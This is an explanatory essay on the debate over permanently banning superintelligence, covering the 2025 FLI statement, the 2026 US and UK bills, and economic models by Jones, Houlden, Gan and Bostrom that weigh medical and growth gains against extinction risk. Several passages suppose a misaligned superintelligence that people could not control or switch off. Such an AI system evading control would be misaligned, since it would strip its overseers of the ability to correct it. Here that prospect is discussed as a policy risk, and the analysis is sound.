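# Forgone benefits and risk-risk tradeoffs of permanently prohibiting superintelligence

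## What a ban on superintelligence would forbid, and what a risk-risk tradeoff is

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including mathematics, persuasion and strategy. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies intend to. Since 2025, a loose alliance of scientists, campaigners and legislators has tried to outlaw building it, because they fear that people could not control such a system and that it might kill everyone. Critics reply that a ban would also cause harm, because medicine and science would advance more slowly, other dangers to humanity would remain, and people would die whom the technology might have saved.

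How high that price is depends on what a law would forbid, and for how long.

### Pause, conditional prohibition, permanent prohibition

Three different proposals are called a ban, and people who argue about one often have another in mind. A pause stops a kind of work for a set time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A conditional prohibition lasts until stated conditions are met, such as scientific agreement that the technology is safe. A permanent prohibition has neither an end date nor conditions for lifting it. A six-month pause would forgo about six months of benefits, a permanent prohibition would forgo all of them, and a conditional prohibition could fall anywhere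 in between.

The best-known text in the debate, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a conditional ban. Released in October 2025, the thirty-word statement asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last at least until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

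The Statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, not on AI in general. In a context note above it, the institute opens with "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", then expresses concern about companies that want to build superintelligence within the coming decade. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, describes the signatories as favouring controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. Many such tools are narrow AI, meaning AI built for a limited range of tasks, such as predicting protein structures.

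The signatories do not all want the same thing. Bengio's comment concerns how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, scientists could never honestly reach the consensus that the Statement requires, and the conditional prohibition would be permanent.

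Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, objected to the "until proven safe" condition because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which Ball wrote that he would have kept silent had the text simply been "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had taken the condition for a concession to people like Ball. Ball's concern about research is valid, because to show that a superintelligence is safe, researchers may need to experiment on systems uncomfortably close to one, and the Statement doesn't specify where they would have to stop. thezvi, who signed it, answers that its purpose is to establish publicly how many people oppose the race, and that detailed policy can come later. Nate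 Soares, who with Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an international halt, also signed, although he would have worded it differently.

### The bills of 2026

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill to "permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI" (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would also make companies pause development of advanced AI until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. In the House version, "advanced" generally means trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*), a scale that GPT-4 had probably passed in 2023. The pause would therefore affect far more of today's industry than the ban, but it could end once the department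 met those conditions.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Standard gives the House wording as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity. Both thresholds are much lower than "all humans at essentially all tasks". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that on the day of the bill's announcement OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could qualify as artificial general intelligence. A regulator who applied the summary's wording literally might have to ban systems that people already use, which would increase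 the forgone benefits.

The British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, avoids measuring intelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign group's draft from that spring, defines the forbidden system as one that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing one would carry up to life in prison. The draft would also outlaw AI research that AI systems carry out with substantial autonomy, and it has no clause for lifting the ban. Under section 7(3), a defendant charged with intentional development could not plead that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind". Ministers would, however, need evidence that the lesser precautions they impose on ordinary developers restrict no more than the threat requires.

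"Permanent" here means that the act contains no test that, once passed, would end the ban. Any later Congress or Parliament could still repeal the act.

By the end of 2026, support for restraining AI, though not for a ban, had spread to the AI companies. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he considers a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman asked for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according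 to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Their ceiling would rise as safeguards improve, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts it with Sanders's fixed ceiling. ControlAI's Miotti had already rejected pacing in September in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, arguing that slowing the approach to superintelligence does nothing about the danger of reaching it.

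Governments have so far declined to ban superintelligence. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers are exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The Trump administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing before release. The American bills went to committee in September, and Sanders intends to reintroduce his when the new Congress meets in January.

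### Forgone benefits and countervailing risks

The objection to all these proposals uses two ideas from the study of ordinary regulation. A forgone benefit is a good that people would have obtained had the law allowed the prohibited thing, such as a drug that nobody developed or the income from an industry that never grew. A risk-risk tradeoff is a choice in which reducing one risk raises another or leaves it in place. In the standard treatment of the subject, *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener distinguish the target risk, which a policy is meant to reduce, from the countervailing risk, which grows as a result. When someone takes aspirin, the headache is the target risk and stomach bleeding is the countervailing risk. Graham and Wiener also ask whether the new danger is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. A policy that moves a danger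 onto other people needs a different defence from one that replaces one danger with another for the same person.

The definition has to include risks left in place because a ban on superintelligence would leave cancer as it is without causing any new cases. Some defenders of a ban will see a moral difference between harming people and failing to rescue them, while critics count the deaths either way. A death from a disease that superintelligence would have cured is both a forgone benefit and a countervailing risk, so anyone adding up the downsides of a ban has to count it only once.

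Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, used this kind of reasoning to criticize the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under the principle's strong form, governments should regulate any activity that might harm health or the environment, even on thin evidence and at high cost. Sunstein argues that this rule forbids every course of action, including regulation. For example, an agency that holds back a drug for fear of side effects leaves patients exposed to the disease. In his view, the rule seems to give guidance only because people focus on one danger and overlook the rest, and because they feel a loss more keenly than a forgone gain.

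On this argument, neither the possibility of catastrophe nor the prospect of curing diseases is enough to decide whether to ban superintelligence. Sunstein does allow for special caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that the precautions do not create equally grave dangers. Ban supporters can fairly claim that superintelligence poses this kind of risk, but critics will argue that a ban does not meet Sunstein's condition.

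### A worked case: Germany's nuclear exit

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity within months, and it shut its last reactors in 2023. The target risk was a reactor accident. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, used hourly data on power plants to estimate how they would have run had the reactors stayed open. It found that coal-fired plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The 2019 working paper put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from about 1,100 deaths a year due to air pollution, or roughly $8 million per death. The version published in 2022 gives a lower and wider range of €3 to €8 billion a year. Like the working paper, it concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate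 the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

If the closed reactors had a yearly chance *p* of an accident that would kill *N* people, closing them would save lives on balance only if *p* × *N* were greater than 1,100. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, estimated that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to that accident could eventually die of it. With *N* at 4,000, *p* would have to exceed 27%, or more than one Chernobyl in Germany every four years. Some estimates of deaths across Europe are much higher, but even with *N* at 40,000, *p* would have to be nearly 3%.

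The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from a model of pollution and its effects on health, because individual deaths can't be traced to a power station. The method compares ways of running the plants that existed, so it can't show whether the exit sped up the building of wind and solar power, which would have saved lives later. It also values avoiding an accident only at the accident's expected cost, but a country may reasonably pay more than that to remove a small chance of losing a whole region. Economists call this attitude risk aversion. Risk-averse people value each further gain less than the one before, so they accept a gamble only if it offers more on average than the sure alternative.

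The case only partly carries over to superintelligence. Coal smoke and reactor accidents are both state risks, dangers that accumulate for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Reactors also have decades of operating history, from which engineers can estimate a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Deploying superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, a danger humanity would incur once, by passing from one condition to another, and there is no record of earlier deployments. *N* could also be everyone. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, more than the roughly 60 million who die each year from all causes.

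### Two views of whose lives count

Whether it is right to compare those two figures depends on whose lives are counted. People who hold a person-affecting view judge an outcome by its effect on people who already exist. On this view, extinction is about eight billion early deaths, which are terrible in the same way as the deaths from disease that a delay would fail to prevent, and can be compared with them.

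On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because the survivors could rebuild and a very long history might follow. He thought most people would hold the opposite view.

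The choice of view also affects how a long delay compares with a permanent ban. For someone alive today, a hundred-year ban and a permanent one are nearly equivalent. On the impersonal view, a century's delay is a small loss if it makes extinction much less likely, but a permanent ban also denies the benefits to every later generation. Defending a permanent ban therefore requires a stronger claim, either that nobody will ever learn to make superintelligence safe or that humanity can get most of what it wants without it.

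## The gains in health, science and growth that critics say a ban would give up

In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, the Center for Data Innovation's summary of his December 2025 op-ed for The Dispatch, Daniel Castro argues that a ban would halt scientific progress, weaken the economy and national security, and break with an American tradition of protecting the freedom to think and innovate. He sees today's AI systems as tools rather than autonomous threats, and says they already contribute to breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* quotes him describing AI as "knowledge applied through computation", which helps explain why he treats a ban as a restriction on inquiry. He would rather have governments monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems.

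When Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September 2026, Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded with a statement. It lists medical breakthroughs, faster research, higher productivity and lower costs for American families (ITIF, 2026). Castro argues that China will not stop just because the United States does, and that a ban would therefore give Beijing a strategic advantage without removing the danger. He also says that the benefits of AI are already tangible, while many of the worst risks remain speculative.

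The comparison between tangible benefits and speculative dangers is uneven. The tangible benefits come from existing systems, and a ban confined to superintelligence would leave most of them in place. The gains from superintelligence are as speculative as its dangers. Castro has a stronger case against the bill he was answering, because Sanders and Casar define superintelligence so broadly. His point about China is a strong objection to one country imposing a ban alone. According to Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but if those failed, Americans would give up the gains and still face the risk from a Chinese system.

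Other opponents of a ban stress that superintelligence could help protect against disasters. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, for example, points out that the AI that could design a deadly virus might also help develop the vaccine.

### Amodei's compressed century

Castro does not quantify what a ban would give up. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did put figures on the gains in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay that does not argue against a ban. He wanted to correct the impression that he was a pessimist, and he presents the risks as the one obstacle to a very good future. His 2026 call for slower development is consistent with the essay, since a delay of a year or two gives up few of the gains he describes.

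Amodei's essay concerns what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, so whether a ban would prevent the gains he describes depends on its wording. The Sanders–Casar definition would cover his system, but a narrower definition might not.

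Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that skill is the main bottleneck, and that millions of AI researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

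Dario Amodei doubts that AI could speed up biological discovery a hundredfold, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Clinical trials would still be needed, but he thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which were highly effective, in nine months. He concludes that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

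Dario Amodei thinks that within 5 to 10 years powerful AI could make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most mental illness, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. Perhaps half of these health benefits could reach the poorest countries in the same period. He says he did not use a rigorous method to draw up the list. He is less confident about economics, where annual growth of 20% in developing countries is his "dream scenario", and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace.

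The essay's figures also imply that a permanent ban would postpone most of these cures by several decades or a century, a point critics tend to pass over. Amodei measures the gains by what human scientists would have achieved unaided over the century, so most of what he describes would arrive eventually without AI. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. If that continued, they would halve in about 34 years and be 95% lower in just under 150. People who are ill now would still lose these cures entirely.

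### Jones's first model: how long to run a dangerous AI

Neither Castro nor Amodei weighs the gains against a stated chance of extinction, but Charles Jones of Stanford does in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), using standard economic tools. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024. Jones tries to identify which assumptions the decision to continue depends on, and he does not claim to settle whether AI should be shut down.

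In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* while it runs, and each year of running it carries the same chance, *δ*, of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀ × e^(*gT*), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). A planner who cares about everyone equally chooses *T*, after which the AI stops and the survivors keep their new level of consumption permanently. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

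The planner needs an exchange rate between consumption and life. Jones uses the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*), where *u* is the utility, or wellbeing, a person gets from consumption and *u*′ is the extra utility from a little more consumption. American estimates of the value of a year of life are about $250,000, and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is currently about 6.

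Running the AI for another year brings a gain of *g* and an expected loss of *δ* × *v*, both as shares of consumption, so the planner should continue until *v* rises to *g*/*δ*. Jones sets *g* at 10% a year, compared with the 2% average in the US over the past 150 years, and tries values for *δ* of 1% and 2%, which he describes as "completely made up". At 2%, the expected loss is 12% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so the planner never switches the AI on. At 1%, the expected loss is 6%, and the planner runs the AI until *v* reaches 10.

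How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which Jones measures with *γ*. When *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value *v* then rises slowly as people get richer, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. That takes 40 years, so the planner accepts a 33% cumulative risk of extinction in return for a 67% chance of reaching that level of consumption.

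With *γ* at 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster. The formula becomes *v* = 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and *v* reaches 10 once people are 57% richer. The planner stops after 4.5 years and accepts a total risk of 4%. With *γ* at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a total risk of 2%.

The same formula implies that richer people should accept less risk for more consumption, because the next dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. With *γ* = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a *v* of 2.5. For them, a 2% yearly risk of death is as bad as losing 5% of consumption, so 10% growth is worth it. The average American should refuse that gamble, and someone who consumes twice the average has a *v* of 13 and should refuse even a 1% risk. Jones calibrates his planner to the average American.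 A planner who used the same formula for the whole world, where most people consume far less, would accept more risk, which gives some support to critics who say that rich campaigners would be denying growth to the poor.

In the model, people can run the AI for a few years, turn it off and keep the benefits. Few supporters of a ban would accept that assumption, because they fear a system that nobody could turn off.

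### When AI also lowers the death rate

In Jones's second model, AI cannot be switched off after launch. Launching carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and the planner compares launching now with never launching. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, the extreme case economists call a singularity. In some versions AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk at which launching is still the better choice.

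| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 1 or less, a planner offered infinite consumption should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a *γ* above 1, which limits how much wealth can improve a life. With *γ* at 2, the average American today has a utility of 6, and an infinitely rich person would have 7. Ordinary growth would provide about half of that improvement without AI, so the planner should accept at most a 7.1% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth.

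Longer life has no such ceiling. Jones writes that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as existential risk, because both concern whether people are alive. In a rough calculation, Jones's 1% annual discount rate and a 1% death rate make the life people can look forward to worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate makes it 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Fifty is three-quarters of 67, so on years of life alone a planner should accept an existential risk of up to 25%. Higher consumption explains the rest of the figures in the table.

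The critics' case therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. A planner with *γ* at 2 should refuse either risk if AI brings only growth, but accept either if it also halves the death rate. By this calculation, Castro's points about productivity and prices matter far less than Amodei's hopes for medicine.

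Jones's assumption that the death rate would stay at 1% forever without AI favours launch. Amodei expects human scientists to match AI's medical gains in time. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate after 100 years, the 25% in the rough calculation would fall to about 22%, or to about 16% if it did so after 50 years.

Whether ordinary medicine could eventually match AI's gains matters most to people who give great weight to future generations. If AI brings wealth but no medical gains, discounting the future less makes a planner more cautious, because extinction destroys more value. Jones finds the reverse if AI also halves the death rate. With very little discounting, the planner should then accept an extinction risk of about 91%, because every later generation would live longer. But if ordinary medicine achieved the same result a century later, the acceptable risk would be about 38%,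 counting only years of life.

Jones also makes a moral assumption in his calculations, treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people find extinction worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. One reason to consider it worse is Parfit's view that the survivors of a lesser catastrophe could rebuild.

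### Growth without AI, and time to make it safer

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing once the AI is off, so the planner has to choose between a dangerous AI and stagnation. Tom Houlden's 2024 post for the effective altruism movement, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, changes the model so that the economy keeps growing at 2% whenever the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth with the AI on and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and the cumulative risk falls from about 31% to about 14%. For some other parameter values, a planner who would have used the AI in Jones's model never uses it.

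Houlden also asks whether people should wait while researchers make AI safer, starting with a six-month pause. He assumes that AI would bring 30% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, and that the pause would cut this risk by either a twentieth or a tenth. The pause increases welfare only if the planner has low risk aversion and either discounts the future little or gets the larger cut in risk. In the other cases, postponing growth lowers welfare by more than the extra safety raises it. But the best case raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses are about 0.4%.

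He then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling exponentially over time. At a rate of 10% a year, a five-year pause reduces the risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a thirteen-year pause reduces it to 0.27%. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and the planner either had low risk aversion or discounted the future little. In August 2025, however, Houlden reported an error in his code, which had stopped at locally best answers and missed better ones. The corrected code finds that pausing is best for some parameter values where the original code did not, so the original results understate the case for waiting.

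### What a smaller risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. During the pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

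In Jones's central case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with other values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These figures exclude future generations. If the planner gives them even modest weight, the central figure rises to 29.5%.

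These calculations also help to evaluate a delay. On Jones's central figures, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about 1.2 years of output to people alive today. A temporary ban that achieved this would be worthwhile if their losses from it were smaller, including the lives lost to postponed medicine. A permanent ban would have to meet the same test with much larger losses, because they would continue after researchers had learned to reduce the risk by other means.

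### The risk figure that the models need

All of these results depend on an assumed level of risk. In Jones's first model, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the result from running AI for 40 years to never starting it, even with logarithmic utility. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, would harm them. If it might not, the risk is lower than the models assume. By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75% chance of catastrophe in its example of development at full speed. That exceeds every figure in the table for a *γ* of 2 or 3, including those that assume infinite consumption and a halved death rate.

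Jones says that delay might be best while researchers can still lower the risk, but in his second model the planner can only launch now or never. In 2026, economists and philosophers examined some of the options in between. Nick Bostrom, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, allows for safety progress in his models and judges the gamble by what it offers people already alive. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) is part of the research on regulators who are still learning how dangerous a technology is. According to Li Gan's summary of that research in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a speed limit that adapts to new evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee.

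Gan's own model concerns a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and research to make it safer. Regulators want to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe at around 1%, and they allow development to be delayed by at most a year so that a foreign rival does not get ahead. Without protection, the most advanced system would pose a monthly risk about 57 times the cap. Safety research must therefore halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the computing power goes to safety, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available.

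A laboratory could keep both promises by doing safety research first and then following its original development path. Its computing power would have grown by then, so it could follow that path with a smaller share and spend the rest on safety. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for this plan to work, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% at full speed to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, which might not kill everyone, so his 8% is not directly comparable with Jones's cutoffs. His figures also depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, since nobody has yet measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

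## Whether superintelligence would reduce other threats to humanity

Jones and Gan count only one threat to humanity as a whole, AI itself. Critics of a ban point out that nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, asteroids and technologies nobody has invented yet could also end civilization. A superintelligence might help defend against all of them, as the Persuasion essay said of AI and vaccines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case in the introduction to the paper whose abstract Marginal Revolution published. He thinks an aligned superintelligence, whose goals match people's, could help governments avoid war and could counter new bioweapons. Without it, he writes, humanity still faces existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, and that risk "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies emerge.

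Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without treatment, the patient faces a state risk, a small daily chance of death that adds up over months. Surgery is a transition risk, with a much larger chance of death on a single day, but a patient who survives it may live for many more years. A patient who waits a year for a better surgeon faces the disease for that year, while one who refuses surgery for good faces it for life. In this analogy, a long delay in building superintelligence would leave humanity exposed to other threats until the delay ended, while a permanent prohibition would leave it exposed indefinitely.

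### The best date to launch, if only survival counts

The simplest model of this choice, which Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), assumes a constant yearly chance *μ* of extinction from causes other than AI. Launching a superintelligence kills everyone with probability *p*, and otherwise permanently ends all the other dangers. While people wait, safety research lowers *p* at a yearly rate *r*. The only aim is to maximize the chance that humanity survives, so deaths from disease in the meantime don't count.

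Humanity lasts until year *t* with probability e^(−*μt*), and a launch in that year succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. The overall chance of success is the product of the two. Waiting slightly longer costs *μ* × (1 − *p*), because another catastrophe might strike before a launch that would have succeeded. It also gains *r* × *p*, the launch risk that research removes. At first *p* is large and waiting is worthwhile. The best time to launch is when the cost and the gain are equal, and solving *μ*(1 − *p*) = *rp* gives the launch risk at which people should stop waiting:

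*p*\* = *μ* / (*μ* + *r*)

The starting risk does not appear in the formula. It affects how long people have to wait, but not how much risk they should accept in the end.

Suppose *μ* is 0.1% a year and launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, which makes *r* about 0.105. Then *p*\* is about 0.9%, and launch risk takes about 38 years to fall that far. Launching then gives humanity about a 95% overall chance of success, compared with 50% for an immediate launch. Launching after 20 years, about 18 years too early, would reduce the chance to 92%. Waiting a full century, more than 60 years too long, would reduce it only to about 90%.

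A permanent prohibition does worse. If the annual background risk *μ* never falls below some fixed level, extinction is eventually certain, and even a very dangerous launch is better than none. But at 0.1% a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years, and *μ* might fall without superintelligence. If treaties, vaccines and other ordinary measures reduced it by 2% a year, humanity would have about a 95% chance of surviving a permanent prohibition. Launching at the best date would raise that to about 97%. If safety research could never get launch risk below 3%, it would be better not to launch at all.

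The model also helps explain why rivals might launch too early. A government that fears destruction in a war may estimate its own yearly risk to be far higher than humanity's. If it estimates 1% a year, it would launch once the launch risk fell to about 9%, although waiting until 0.9% would be better for humanity. Safety research can even backfire. If a published technique cut launch risk from 12% to 5%, that government would launch immediately instead of waiting.

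### How large the other dangers are

The value of *μ* is hard to estimate because nobody has observed a human extinction. Only the natural part of it has a long record. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites work by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the history of natural catastrophes and the typical survival of other mammal species to put the combined extinction risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. Asteroids therefore add almost nothing to the critics' case. People can already deal with some of them, as NASA showed in 2022 when it changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

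Nearly all the danger comes from human activity, and estimates of it rely on judgment. The best known are in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. He warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. In a 2024 talk, he judged that the danger from climate change had since fallen and the danger from nuclear war had grown. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the combined risk from dangerous future technologies other than AI, such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, at about 8%, compared with 10% for AI. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08% a year.

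Professional forecasters are less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, debated these risks with subject experts. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. The experts' medians were 6% and 3%. Subtracting the AI median from the total gives a rough estimate for all other causes of about 0.6% among superforecasters and 3% among experts.

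The table applies the formula to these estimates, again assuming that launch risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year. It includes a yearly risk of 1% for comparison and the 0.1% that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for today's hazard, which they take from the economist Nicholas Stern.

| Basis for *μ* | Yearly risk (*μ*) | Best launch risk (*p*\*) | Years of waiting | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
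| Natural dangers only, upper limit | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 102 | 99.99% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 62 | 99% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 47 | 98% |
| Future technologies other than AI, 8% a century | 0.08% | 0.8% | 39 | 96% |
| Stern's figure | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 | 95% |
| A yearly risk of 1% | 1% | 9% | 17 | 77% |

None of the published estimates justifies a launch risk above 1%. Launching at a 10% risk would improve humanity's chance of survival only if *μ* were at least about 1.2% a year, which is a 69% chance of extinction per century from causes other than AI. Slower safety progress also raises the acceptable risk but lengthens the wait. If launch risk fell by only 1% a year, *p*\* would be about 9% with Stern's figure, and reaching it would take 170 years.

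The formula treats all these dangers as a constant risk over time, but most of the 8% is transition risk, which would come with particular inventions, such as a cheap way to make a deadly pathogen. The order of inventions therefore matters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that an aligned superintelligence would probably help humanity get through later inventions safely, which is a reason to build it first. Even if this is right, the tradeoff also depends on how soon the other inventions would arrive if superintelligence were banned, since people would be developing them without its help.

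The estimates also leave out disasters that most of humanity would survive. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 9% chance and experts a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. A critic who cares mainly about people now alive can fairly say that *μ* understates the risks that would remain under a ban.

### Whether faster growth makes the world safer

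A constant *μ* is the least realistic part of Binder's model, because technology both creates and removes dangers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and the economist Philip Trammell have developed a theory of how this works over several versions of a paper. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), faster growth may raise the danger in each year and still lower the total danger, because people become rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner. Aschenbrenner's 2020 version already contained this main idea, and Gan cites a revision from January 2026.

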